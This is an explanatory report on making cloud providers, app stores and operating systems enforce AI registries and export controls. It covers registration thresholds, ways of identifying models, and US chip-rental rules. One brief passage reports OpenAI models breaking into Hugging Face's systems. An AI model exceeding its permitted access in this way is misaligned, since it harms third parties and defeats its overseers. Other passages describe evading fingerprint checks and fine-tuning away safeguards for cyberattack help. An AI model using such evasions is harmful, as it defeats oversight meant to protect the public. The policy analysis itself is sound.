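# Cloud providers, app stores and operating systems as enforcers of AI rules

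## Platforms as enforcers of AI rules

An AI system reaches its users through services that other companies provide. It runs on specialised chips, usually in a cloud provider's data centre, and many people use it through an app downloaded from an app store onto a phone with Apple's or Google's operating system. A company that carries, hosts or distributes other people's software or services is an *intermediary*. A government that wants AI developers to obey a rule can pursue each developer that breaks it, or it can order intermediaries to withhold their services from developers that do not comply. Such an order makes the intermediary an *enforcement point*, a company or technical layer that can make a rule effective by refusing service to an AI system.

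In the strictest version of this idea, cloud providers, app stores and operating-system makers check each AI system against an official *registry* and reject any that is not listed. To have an AI model or service listed, its provider applies to a public authority and meets the conditions the authority has set. The product is then a *registered AI system*.

### Why regulators look to intermediaries

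AI developers and users are numerous, and many live outside the regulator's territory. Regulators also know little about what developers do. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that work on the most capable models happens largely inside private companies. Authorities therefore often rely on what those companies report about themselves, and the companies have growing reasons to obscure the results. They propose involving the firms that supply the computing power. Very few firms can host the training of an advanced model. Each typically serves several AI developers and can identify the customers that matter by how much computing they buy.

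Platforms that enforce AI rules would have a role similar to that of banks and airlines. Anti-money-laundering standards require banks to keep records, verify identities and block illicit transfers, and aviation rules require airlines to check passengers and sometimes deny them boarding. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo describes how firms with such duties use contracts to secure the right to inspect third parties, then pressure or punish those that break the rules. Van Loo sees this as a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but warns that a badly designed scheme creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority", since a private firm then decides who may do business.

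### From chip to user

Suppose a small company sells a study assistant that explains the solution to any maths problem a student photographs. The company first has to make a model from data, which is called *training*. Training produces a file of learned numbers, the *weights*. Each time a student sends in a problem, the company runs the finished model, which is called *inference*. Training and inference both use processing power, or *compute*. Engineers measure training compute in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

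**Chips.** Few companies make AI chips. *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, counts chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. A manufacturer can refuse to sell, and a government can forbid the sale. US export rules rank chips by *total processing performance* (TPP), which is roughly the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. The manufacturer knows who bought the chips and how many, but usually can't see how the buyer uses them. A chip in a cloud data centre may serve a hospital in the morning and a study assistant in the afternoon. Refusing a sale therefore affects everything the buyer would run on the chips, and nobody could use it to stop one unregistered app.

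**Cloud.** The study company rents its chips through *infrastructure as a service* (IaaS), the renting of raw computing power and storage over the internet. The cloud provider can refuse a customer or shut off a *workload*, a computing job the customer runs on rented machines. According to Synergy Research Group figures in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon Web Services had 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Together, these three American companies took 61% of a $168 billion market. Alibaba and Oracle had 4% each and SpaceX had 3%.

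Those shares cover every kind of cloud customer, and ownership of AI hardware is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Even the leading developers rent most of their computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity in December 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic each owned very little of the hardware they used. Google's and Meta's AI laboratories, by contrast, use their parent companies' machines, so each company would have to refuse service to itself. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover such in-house computing too, so that a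 technology company cannot escape them by declaring that it has no customer.

A cloud provider can see billing records and basic technical data on how its hardware is working without opening anyone's files. It can also carry out a *know-your-customer* (KYC) check, which establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Heim and colleagues judge that providers could probably use such data to tell large-scale training from inference and measure how much compute a job has consumed. A very large job is hard to hide because it occupies many chips for a long time. For example, a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second takes about 116 days, even if every chip works at its peak throughout. A small job like the study assistant's may need a few chips for a few days and would look like thousands of others.

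Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider cannot tell what material a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a required safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that customers will one day be able to prove such facts without disclosing anything else. One building block is *remote attestation*, in which a machine's hardware produces a signed report of what software the machine is running.

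**App store.** The study company submits an app to reach students' phones. In the UK, according to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), developers must use Apple's App Store to distribute apps for iPhones and iPads, Android developers rely largely on Google's Play Store, and every app has to pass the store's review. The store can reject the app or remove it later. It can see the developer's account and the app file, and it can recognise the same file again by computing a *hash*, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. But the model usually runs on a remote server, so the company could replace it without altering the app or its hash.

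Reviewers also have little time. *The Drive For Age Assurance Is Turning App Stores Into Childhood Regulators* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports figures cited by the law professor Michael Veale, which put review time at about 13 minutes per app at Apple and an average of six minutes at Samsung's Galaxy Store. Veale says Samsung's staff usually do not open the app at all. That is too little time to assess an AI model, but plenty to look up a registration number.

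The last company in the chain makes the phone's operating system. The CMA's *SMS decision notice Google* defines a mobile operating system as an intermediary between the hardware and the software on a device, which enables applications to run. The operating system can block an app at installation or at launch. To do this, it relies on *code signing*, which attaches a cryptographic signature to software so that a device can check who issued it and that nobody has altered it. This gives the operating system good information about an app's origin but very little about how the AI behind it behaves.

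Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* gives each system's share of smartphone sales for the third quarter of 2026. HarmonyOS is Huawei's system.

| Market | Android | iOS (Apple) | HarmonyOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| United States | 46% | 54% | – |
| China | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| India | 92% | 8% | – |

The phones in use lag behind sales, but the market shares are similar. The CMA's *Appendix A*, which uses web-traffic data, reports that Android ran on 69% to 75% of the world's smartphones in every year from 2016 to 2024. The CMA (2025) found that Apple's and Google's platforms account for 90 to 100% of mobile devices in Britain.

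The Android figure overstates what Google could enforce. Anyone may build a device on the open-source version of Android, and some Huawei phones run a version with Huawei's services in place of Google's. Google, objecting to the CMA's treatment of it, counts 1,300 manufacturers of Android phones. It also says that most Android users have at some point installed apps from a rival store or a developer's website. Google had a reason to stress this because it was arguing that it faces competition, but users can install apps in these ways. Android's share of phones therefore doesn't show the Play Store's share of app distribution. In the UK, developers must use the App Store to distribute iPhone apps, so its share of those apps follows directly from that rule.

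**User.** The student at the end of the chain may never use an app store, because the company can offer the same assistant on a website. The browser is then the only platform between them, and the browser market is also concentrated. In Britain, Safari accounts for 80 to 90% of browser use on Apple's mobile devices, and Chrome accounts for 70 to 80% on Android. A more determined user can avoid the company altogether by using an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone can download and run. If the model runs on the student's own computer, no cloud provider or app store can block it.

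### When making an intermediary responsible works

Legal scholars call these arrangements *gatekeeper liability*. The debate is still framed by a question Kraakman posed in *Gatekeepers* (1986): when should the law hold people liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor chiefly profited from, but might have prevented? Kraakman's examples were accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire people without permission to work. Such liability tends to work when the gatekeeper can detect the breach and stop it at little expense, and when the wrongdoer cannot easily bypass the gatekeeper.

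How easily an intermediary can detect a violation depends heavily on the rule. A cloud provider can notice an enormous training run and an app store can notice a missing registration number, but neither can readily tell whether the study assistant gives children harmful advice. A registry helps because an expert authority judges the system once, and the store or cloud provider then only has to establish whether a given system is the one registered. This can still be difficult, as the example of the swapped model suggests, but it is a much smaller task than judging safety.

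A company can close an account in minutes, but every refusal loses a customer, and Veale observes that app reviewers' pay depends on admitting apps and keeping developers happy. Heavy fines, by contrast, encourage refusals. If a store risks a large penalty for each unregistered app it lets through, and loses almost nothing by rejecting a harmless one from a small developer, it will reject too many. Stricter liability can also alter prices, contract terms, business models and investment in ways that lawmakers may not have intended, according to Lefouili and Madio's *The economics of platform liability* (2022).

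A wrongdoer's alternatives depend on the size of the system. A developer who needs tens of thousands of advanced chips has only a few possible suppliers. The study company could move to any of a dozen smaller clouds, or to one in another country. Heim and colleagues concede that their scheme depends on adoption by many governments, because AI work would otherwise move to wherever oversight is lax. On phones, competition regulators complicate enforcement because they want developers to have more ways of reaching users, and somebody has to police each new one. In October 2025 the CMA gave both Apple and Google "strategic market status", which lets it act to improve competition on their platforms.

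Meeting all these conditions may not be enough. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), an essay published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if combining it with direct liability for wrongdoers deters misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives. It adds that this is very hard to demonstrate. The essay is about corporate wrongdoing, but the same test can be applied to AI rules. A regulator can directly fine a large AI company with local offices, so it gains little by involving the company's cloud provider. The case for involving intermediaries is stronger when the developer is abroad, anonymous or unable to pay a fine.

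Intermediaries rarely volunteer to enforce rules. In the dispute over checking children's ages online, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics told Stokel-Walker that platforms had been trying to hand the checks to device manufacturers, to avoid both the liability and the friction for new users. The layer that ends up with a duty may therefore not be the one best able to perform it.

### Reporting, verifying and refusing

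Discussions of platform enforcement often conflate three duties with very different demands. *Reporting* means passing information to an authority. *Verifying* means checking whether a customer's identity, activity or system is what the customer claims. *Refusing* means withholding service or cutting it off.

A cloud provider with a duty to report would tell the regulator that the company behind the study assistant had rented a certain amount of compute. If it had a duty to verify, it would confirm the company's identity and check the assistant against the registry. If it had a duty to refuse, it would not host the assistant until it appeared in the registry. A mistaken refusal is much more harmful than a mistaken report, because it takes a lawful product away from all its users at once, while a mistaken report takes up an afternoon of an official's time.

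The duties to report, verify and refuse can each exist without the others. A provider that reports without verifying only passes on what the customer says about itself. A provider that verifies without refusing can find a missing registration and keep the service running while the authority decides what to do. Refusing without verifying is the worst combination, because the store blocks honest developers who filled in a form badly and admits anyone who copies a valid registration number from another app.

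Heim and colleagues also separate reporting from record keeping. They argue that in many cases providers should keep usage records internally and disclose them only when existing law requires it, for example under a warrant. A very large training run, however, might justify a report to the government without any request. Their main example was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It directed the US government to require cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. The paper proposed that providers also verify what domestic developers were doing and refuse service to those who broke the rules.

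As of December 2026, parts of such a regime exist in different places. China has app stores check AI services before listing them, US export rules now cover rented computing power, and lawmakers have required operating-system makers to signal a user's age to apps. The Chinese checks come closest to a registry in which platforms refuse unregistered services. A law requiring developers to register binds only the developers unless it also orders a cloud provider, app store or operating-system maker to turn away those who haven't registered. Heim and colleagues listed refusing to deploy an unlicensed model among the things a cloud provider could do, but described their scheme as a conceptual model that was not yet ready to implement.

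## Registering an AI system and recognising it later

The company behind the study assistant could register itself, the model, the app, or every running copy of the assistant. The choice determines what an intermediary can check. An app store with a list of registered developers can confirm that the company is registered, but not which model answers the students' questions.

### What goes on the list

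New York's registry will list developers. Under the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, from 1 January 2027 a large developer of the most advanced models will need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate one in New York. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the statement names the developer, its offices, its main owners and three contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, or earlier if a model changes owner or the information changes materially. The state publishes the names of developers that have filed. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that registration had opened by mid-November.

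A list of developers is short, and officials can use it to see whom to call after an accident. But it does not include models, and the section does not require cloud providers or app stores to refuse developers missing from it. The $1,000 daily penalty for failing to file is also small. A full year costs $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the act.

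Registering models would address the risk closer to its source. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep a registry of the most advanced models. Developers would report each model's size, training compute, training data, security measures and any test results. Models would not have to pass a test, because McKernon and colleagues considered safety standards too immature to enforce. A registered model would therefore be known to the government but not necessarily safe.

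It is also hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. OpenAI's GPT-3 started as a family of eight models and had grown to at least fifty by 2024. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer register a family and describe only its most capable members. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the family's previous maximum in size, training compute or training data by about 20%. Otherwise, the developer would report only its name. Every version would have to meet the strictest requirements that apply to any version in the family, to discourage developers from putting everything into one family.

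The European Union's AI Act registers AI systems by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. Explaining homework is not among them, but an assistant that does this would be high-risk if a school used it to mark exams. A system defined by its use is closer to what an app store distributes, although McKernon and colleagues describe the EU database as mainly a contact directory.

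The EU amended the Act in 2026. Obligations on stand-alone high-risk systems, the kind the database is meant for, will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect.

A provider that decides its system is exempt from the high-risk rules, for example because the system only prepares work that a person then completes, must still register it. The Commission's draft of the amendment would have removed this duty. The EU's data protection bodies objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust, as the law firm Taylor Wessing reports. Lawmakers kept the duty and simplified the form. Without these entries in the database, a platform could not distinguish a provider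 that had claimed an exemption from one that had ignored the law.

AI *agents*, which carry out tasks such as sending messages or buying goods, may need a smaller unit of identification. Two agents that run on the same model can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions, or because an attacker has hijacked one of them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each *instance*, roughly one user's session with a system. The identifier would have one part for the system and another for the instance. It could link to the system's documentation and past incidents, and to any other instances that this one had started. If an agent started a dozen others to make scam calls, investigators could follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

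*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds two things that such an identifier could carry. *Identity binding* links an agent to a person or company, as a licence plate links a car to its driver. *Certification* vouches for some property of the agent, such as which tools it can use. The paper also cites the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Sites with its certificate turned out to be less trustworthy than sites without one. A registration number could mislead users in the same way if dubious developers are the keenest to display it.

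Later work has focused on linking these identifiers to each other and to people. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one service's domain, from global ones, which work across the internet. A registry shared by several platforms would need global identifiers. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a four-layer identity for an agent, with a cryptographic link to a human's existing identity. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and no technical standard covers the whole process of delegating tasks to them.

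No authority could approve millions of sessions one by one, so instance identifiers are better suited to tracing what happened than to deciding what may run. A host could issue them automatically under a registered system's entry.

### What triggers registration

Most existing thresholds use training compute. New York's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. McKernon and colleagues would register a model that meets any of these conditions:

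- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute
- at least 10^14 *tokens* of training data, a token being a word or part of a word
- at least 10^12 active parameters, meaning learned numbers that the model uses while running
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the developer trained it mainly on data from a dangerous field such as biological weapons, or if it has been shown to make such work easier

Developers know their training compute before release, but it is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a model can become more capable after training if it reasons for longer or tries many answers. A capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training may then take only 10^24. A developer can also stay below a compute threshold by building on an existing model. New York closes part of this gap by counting any later training that the developer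 applies to an earlier model.

A threshold based on capability would target the danger directly. McKernon and colleagues would prefer one, but they judged the tests available in 2024 inadequate. A trigger based on use, like the EU's, accounts for the different risks of marking exams and explaining homework. But a customer can change the use without changing the software, so the platform may never notice.

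Registration could also depend on the number of users. App stores already count downloads, and the study company would not have to register until it had grown. But registration would come late, and a model that a small criminal group used for cyberattacks might never have enough users to require it. A developer's revenue or spending is a rough substitute. New York's filing duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which leaves out a well-funded company that has not yet sold anything. A bill that state legislators introduced in October 2026 would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026).

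McKernon and colleagues recommend registration before public release, because requiring it earlier would burden developers with entries for experiments that never reach the public. They accept that a model can do harm before it is registered. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Citing OpenAI's own report, Andrš (2026) writes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. A registry that required entries only at release would not have included that model. New York's law also applies to developing and operating a model, so it can cover such cases earlier.

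If registration is required only above a threshold, a platform cannot tell why a model is missing from the registry without knowing how the developer trained it. The developer may have broken the law, or the model may be too small to need an entry. McKernon and colleagues want companies to check that the models they use are registered, but only if those models meet the registration criteria. They expect developers to guarantee to large customers that a model is either registered or exempt. For a small app, a store would have to trust that guarantee unless the registry also issued certificates of exemption.

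### Four ways to recognise a system

A registration number alone proves little, because anyone can copy it. Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper on identifiers describes three ways to abuse an ID: altering it in transit, forging one in someone else's name, and attaching a genuine one to a different system. To prevent the third, the registry must tie each entry to the system itself.

The simplest way to link a model to its registry entry is a hash of its weights. The developer records the hash in the registry, and the platform computes the hash of the file it has received. Identical files always produce the same hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody can in practice construct a different file that matches. A match is therefore nearly conclusive evidence that the file is the registered one. But an app store cannot compute the hash of a model that runs on a remote server.

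A developer can also sign the weights, much as app developers sign their software. The registry would publish a key that anyone can use to verify the signature, even on a version that the registry has not listed. A valid signature does not show that the model is safe. Anyone who steals the signing key can sign anything, and an old signature still looks valid after the authority withdraws a model, unless the platform checks a list of withdrawn models.

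The host of a model on a remote server can provide a signed statement of what it is running. If the host uses remote attestation, the app store does not have to rely on the host's word. The store still has to establish that students' questions go to that machine. Ansari's list of threats to such checks includes operators that lie about which model they run or subvert attestation. None of the twenty mechanisms he examined was adequate against an operator with the resources of a state.

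*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that applies a similar idea to agents. The prototype uses cryptographic proofs to show which program ran and treats the program file as the agent's identity, so an operator can't secretly substitute other code. But an ordinary software update would apparently also give the agent a new identity, which someone would have to link to the old one.

The remaining method is a *behavioural fingerprint*. The checker asks a system a fixed set of questions and compares its answers with those of the registered model. An app store could do this through the app, without access to the weights. But the result is only a probability that the two models match. An operator that recognises the questions can also send them to the registered model and use a different model for everyone else.

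### A compressed and fine-tuned copy

Suppose a developer registers an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Stored as 16-bit numbers, the weights take up 800 gigabytes and fill ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The study company compresses every number to 4 bits, so the weights take up 200 gigabytes and fit on three chips, leaving aside the extra memory needed to run the model. The company then *fine-tunes* the model (trains it further) on worked solutions to maths problems.

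A second company compresses the same model in the same way, but fine-tunes it to comply with requests the original refuses, such as help with a cyberattack. A platform that wants to recognise the two copies would get these results:

| Method | What the checker needs | Result for both copies | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The weights file | No match | Rejects harmless changes |
| Developer's signature | The file and the developer's public key | The original signature no longer fits | Accepts a bad model from a known signer |
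| Host's signed statement | A machine whose reports the checker trusts | An accurate report of an unlisted file | Misses questions sent to another machine |
| Behavioural fingerprint | Answers from the running system | A probable match with the original | Accepts copies without safeguards |

None of the methods separates the maths tutor from the cyberattack assistant. Both fail the hash check. Each company could sign its own copy, but the signature would identify only the company. Both would probably pass the fingerprint check, because most of their answers still resemble the original's. The checker could add dangerous requests to its questions and might then notice the difference, but that would be a safety test, which the registry was supposed to make unnecessary.

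The fingerprint also needs a cut-off, the minimum score that counts as a match. Suppose the original gives the expected answer to 190 of 200 questions and unrelated models give it to about 60. A store that requires 130 would recognise a tutor that scores 170 but miss a heavily retrained copy that scores 110. It would also wrongly match a model that shares no weights with the original but scores 140 because its developer trained it to imitate the original's answers. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

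A match is least informative about whether a model's safeguards are still intact, and those safeguards may be why the authority accepted the model. Ansari finds that fine-tuning removes controls built into a model, although controls that a platform applies from outside can survive. A registry that treats every descendant of an approved model as approved would therefore admit copies that have lost their built-in safeguards, which are the ones it has most reason to exclude.

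It would be better to record the change. A host that offers fine-tuning could certify that the new file was made from the registered one by a stated procedure. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a fine-tuned system should get a new identifier linked to the original's. The platform could then tell which system the new one came from, and the authority could decide which changes require a fresh review. Recording changes is harder when people run models themselves. For these cases, the 2024 paper mentions only a possible automated service, like the one that issues security certificates to websites, and leaves the details to future work.

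### Who answers for the modified copy

The 20% rule in McKernon and colleagues' proposal would not catch either copy, because it mostly tracks growth and a developer can remove a safeguard without making the model larger. If the fine-tuning takes 10^21 FLOP, it adds 0.0005% to the model's training compute, and neither copy has more parameters than the original. Even if the original developer had made the change, it would normally only have to report the new version's name. The proposal does require a new entry when a model becomes much better at something dangerous, but this depends on reliable tests, which McKernon and colleagues said did not yet exist.

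New York's law leaves a similar gap. A frontier developer must publish a report before it releases a "substantially modified version" of a model, but the largest developers set their own criteria for a substantial change in their safety frameworks. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the 10^26 threshold. The study company has used a tiny fraction of that, so on a plain reading it has no duty to report on its copy. The original developer reports only on the versions it releases itself.

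*New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's statement on signing the act. According to the statement, a developer that reports an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may explain the limits of what it knows. This is fair to the developer, which may never have heard of the company that made the change, but the official report may then come from someone who cannot explain what went wrong.

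The EU places more responsibility on the company that makes the change. According to Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a business that substantially modifies or repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the obligations of a provider. If a school-software firm turned the study assistant into an exam marker, that firm would have to comply. This makes sense because the firm knows what it changed and can withdraw its own product. It works less well when somebody modifies an open-weight model anonymously, because the original developer cannot recall the copies and the authority has nobody else to contact.

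### Allow-lists and block-lists

If a platform may carry only what is in a registry, the registry is an *allow-list*. A *block-list* names what the platform must refuse, and everything else is allowed. The AI Act bans nine practices, among them social scoring and apps that create non-consensual intimate images. Because the Act lists practices rather than individual apps, somebody has to establish what an app does before an app store can tell whether it is banned.

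If a developer changes a single number in a model's weights, the model's hash no longer matches the one on the list. An allow-list then blocks even a harmless update until the developer registers it, which is annoying but can be corrected. A block-list would let a banned model back in, so hashes suit allow-lists but are almost useless against anyone determined to evade a block-list.

Fingerprints, by contrast, can help to find altered copies of a banned model, but they are risky as proof that a model is approved. Even on a block-list, a small error rate can affect many developers. Suppose a store tests 50,000 AI apps, of which 100 use a banned model. A fingerprint that detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 apps correctly and 499 wrongly. About 85% of the flagged apps would not be using a banned model, so the store would need a second check before removing any.

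An allow-list puts the burden of proof on every developer, while a block-list requires the authority to identify a dangerous model first. In 2024, Chan and colleagues recommended a milder approach, in which services continue to admit AI systems without an identifier but restrict them, for example by limiting how many requests they can make. A platform could treat unregistered AI systems the same way while it finds out whether they need to be registered.

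Even this requires the platform to know it is dealing with AI. Chan and colleagues (2025) note that a service used by both agents and ordinary software may struggle to demand identifiers from agents, because ordinary programs have none. An app store has a similar problem if a developer submits the study assistant as a calculator without mentioning the model behind it.

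## Export controls and rented computing power

A company that sells AI chips knows what it is selling, whereas an app store may not notice that a calculator contains an AI model. Since October 2022, the United States has relied on chip sellers to keep advanced chips away from Chinese companies by requiring a government licence for such sales. For most of that time, Chinese companies could still legally rent the chips, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts renting as well.

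### How a seller becomes an enforcer

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations classify most advanced AI chips as 3A090 and computers that contain them as 4A090. A seller needs a licence to send these chips or computers to Macau or to any country in *Country Group D:5*, the bureau's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

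A seller also needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the buyer itself is located. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that this has been the law since November 2023 and that the bureau reminded exporters of it in May 2026. The Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company therefore counts as Chinese, so the seller has to find out who owns its customer.

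The rules still apply to the chip after the first sale. Sending it from a dealer in Malaysia to Vietnam is a *re-export*, and passing it to another company within Malaysia is an *in-country transfer*. Either can require an American licence even when no American takes part.

Other restrictions depend on the buyer's plans. Under an *end-use control*, a seller needs a licence for an otherwise ordinary product if the seller knows that the buyer wants it for, say, a missile programme. The regulations define knowledge broadly, to include "awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a seller chooses to ignore facts or avoid learning them. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to replace the words "high probability" and add a reasonable-person test, but the old wording stayed in place.

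The bureau has recently made more use of that definition, so sellers can no longer count on ignorance to protect them. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a settlement that depended on what the exporter had reason to know, and calls this an escalation. The standard itself dates to 1996, according to an earlier post on NYU's compliance blog.

A *red flag* is a warning sign that a seller has to look into before it completes a deal. Examples include an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business and a buyer who won't say what the goods are for. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* reports that the bureau added eight more red flags in December 2024. If a seller ships the goods without getting an explanation for a red flag, officials have good evidence that it knew about the violation.

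Sellers must keep their records for five years so that investigators can reconstruct a deal years later. Compute Law Blog (2026) gives the maximum civil penalty as $374,474 per violation, though the law allows a fine of twice the value of the transaction where that is higher. The blog also notes that recent cases have cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars. People who break the rules wilfully can be sent to prison.

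A licence can also turn the buyer into an enforcer. In January 2026 the bureau relaxed its policy on direct sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. It had presumed that it would deny such licences, and now decides case by case. The rule, in the Federal Register (2026), attaches conditions to any rental of the chips:

- The buyer must describe how it will check its own customers and keep military users out.
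- The exporter must list every intended remote user from China, Russia and six other places.
- The data centre may not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone whom the application did not name, unless the bureau agrees.

An independent American laboratory must also test a sample of each shipment, and total sales to China may not exceed half of the American sales of the same chip. The bureau kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies outside China, so a Chinese company has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Singapore.

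### Why renting was not exporting

In January 2009 the bureau issued an advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. As the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains, the bureau looked at what the customer received. It counted as an export if hardware left the country or a foreigner could download software. A foreigner could use software on an American server without this counting as an export, provided they received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

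In 2009 this was a sensible way to treat ordinary online services. Once chips became scarce and essential to AI, the same treatment meant a Chinese company needed a licence to buy even one H100 but not to rent ten thousand of them in Malaysia, provided the owner of the chips was not Chinese.

Not everyone wanted to close the gap in export controls by banning chip rentals. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) told the Commerce Department that renting gives a government more control than selling. A seller has little power over a chip after delivery, while a cloud provider can keep checking its customer and end the service at any time. The United States can therefore monitor Chinese developers who rent chips and cut off their access if a danger appears.

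Heim and Egan therefore proposed that providers verify the customers who use the most computing and refuse those on the *Entity List*, the bureau's blacklist of organisations. The Commerce Department would collect figures every six months on how much computing each region rented, which might reveal a developer that had split a large job into small ones. They expected a blanket ban to take business away from American providers, encourage China to develop its own chips and send customers to countries with weaker oversight.

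The disagreement is over whether the government would ever have a provider cut off a customer. If officials learn too late what a customer has trained, ending the service does not recover the model's weights. Heim and Egan also assumed that American companies would rent out most of the computing power. A Singapore company with Chinese backers has less reason to report on its customers or disconnect them.

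### Early attempts to close the gap

The first attempts to control foreign use of American cloud services were aimed at hackers. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. It also gave the department a way to prohibit or restrict accounts from places that foreign hackers used heavily. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 added the reports on foreign customers' AI training. These would cover models that could assist in cyberattacks and were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to identify their customers.

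In January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to implement both orders. Each provider would have had to run a written identification programme that covered its foreign resellers, and certify it to the department every year. Providers would mainly have had to verify customers and report to Commerce, and would have had to refuse service only if Commerce singled out a customer or a country. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reports. The identity checks rested on Trump's 2021 order, but the department does not appear to have finalised the rule for those either.

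The Biden administration's last attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, went much further. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how this would have affected rentals. In the middle tier, which contained most of the world, a data centre needing many chips would have had to pass American vetting in advance or fit within a limit on its country's total. Vetting would have let the American government see who the operator's customers were and made it hard to serve Chinese ones. The rule would also have controlled the export of some model weights.

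Chipmakers and allied governments protested the AI Diffusion Rule. Critics argued that countries short of American chips would turn to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese ones, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, which had not yet been enforced. The formal repeal did not come until November 2026, so for eighteen months exporters had to work out which parts of the official text still mattered.

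Congress meanwhile considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the export-control statute. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports that the House passed it by 369 votes to 22. That margin suggests that few in either party still defended the 2009 position. Commerce nevertheless based its November rule on the existing Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

### Section 744.24

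The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds an end-use control, section 744.24, to the regulations. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The amount is significant above 12,000,000 *aggregate TPP*, the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. Officials decide applications case by case.

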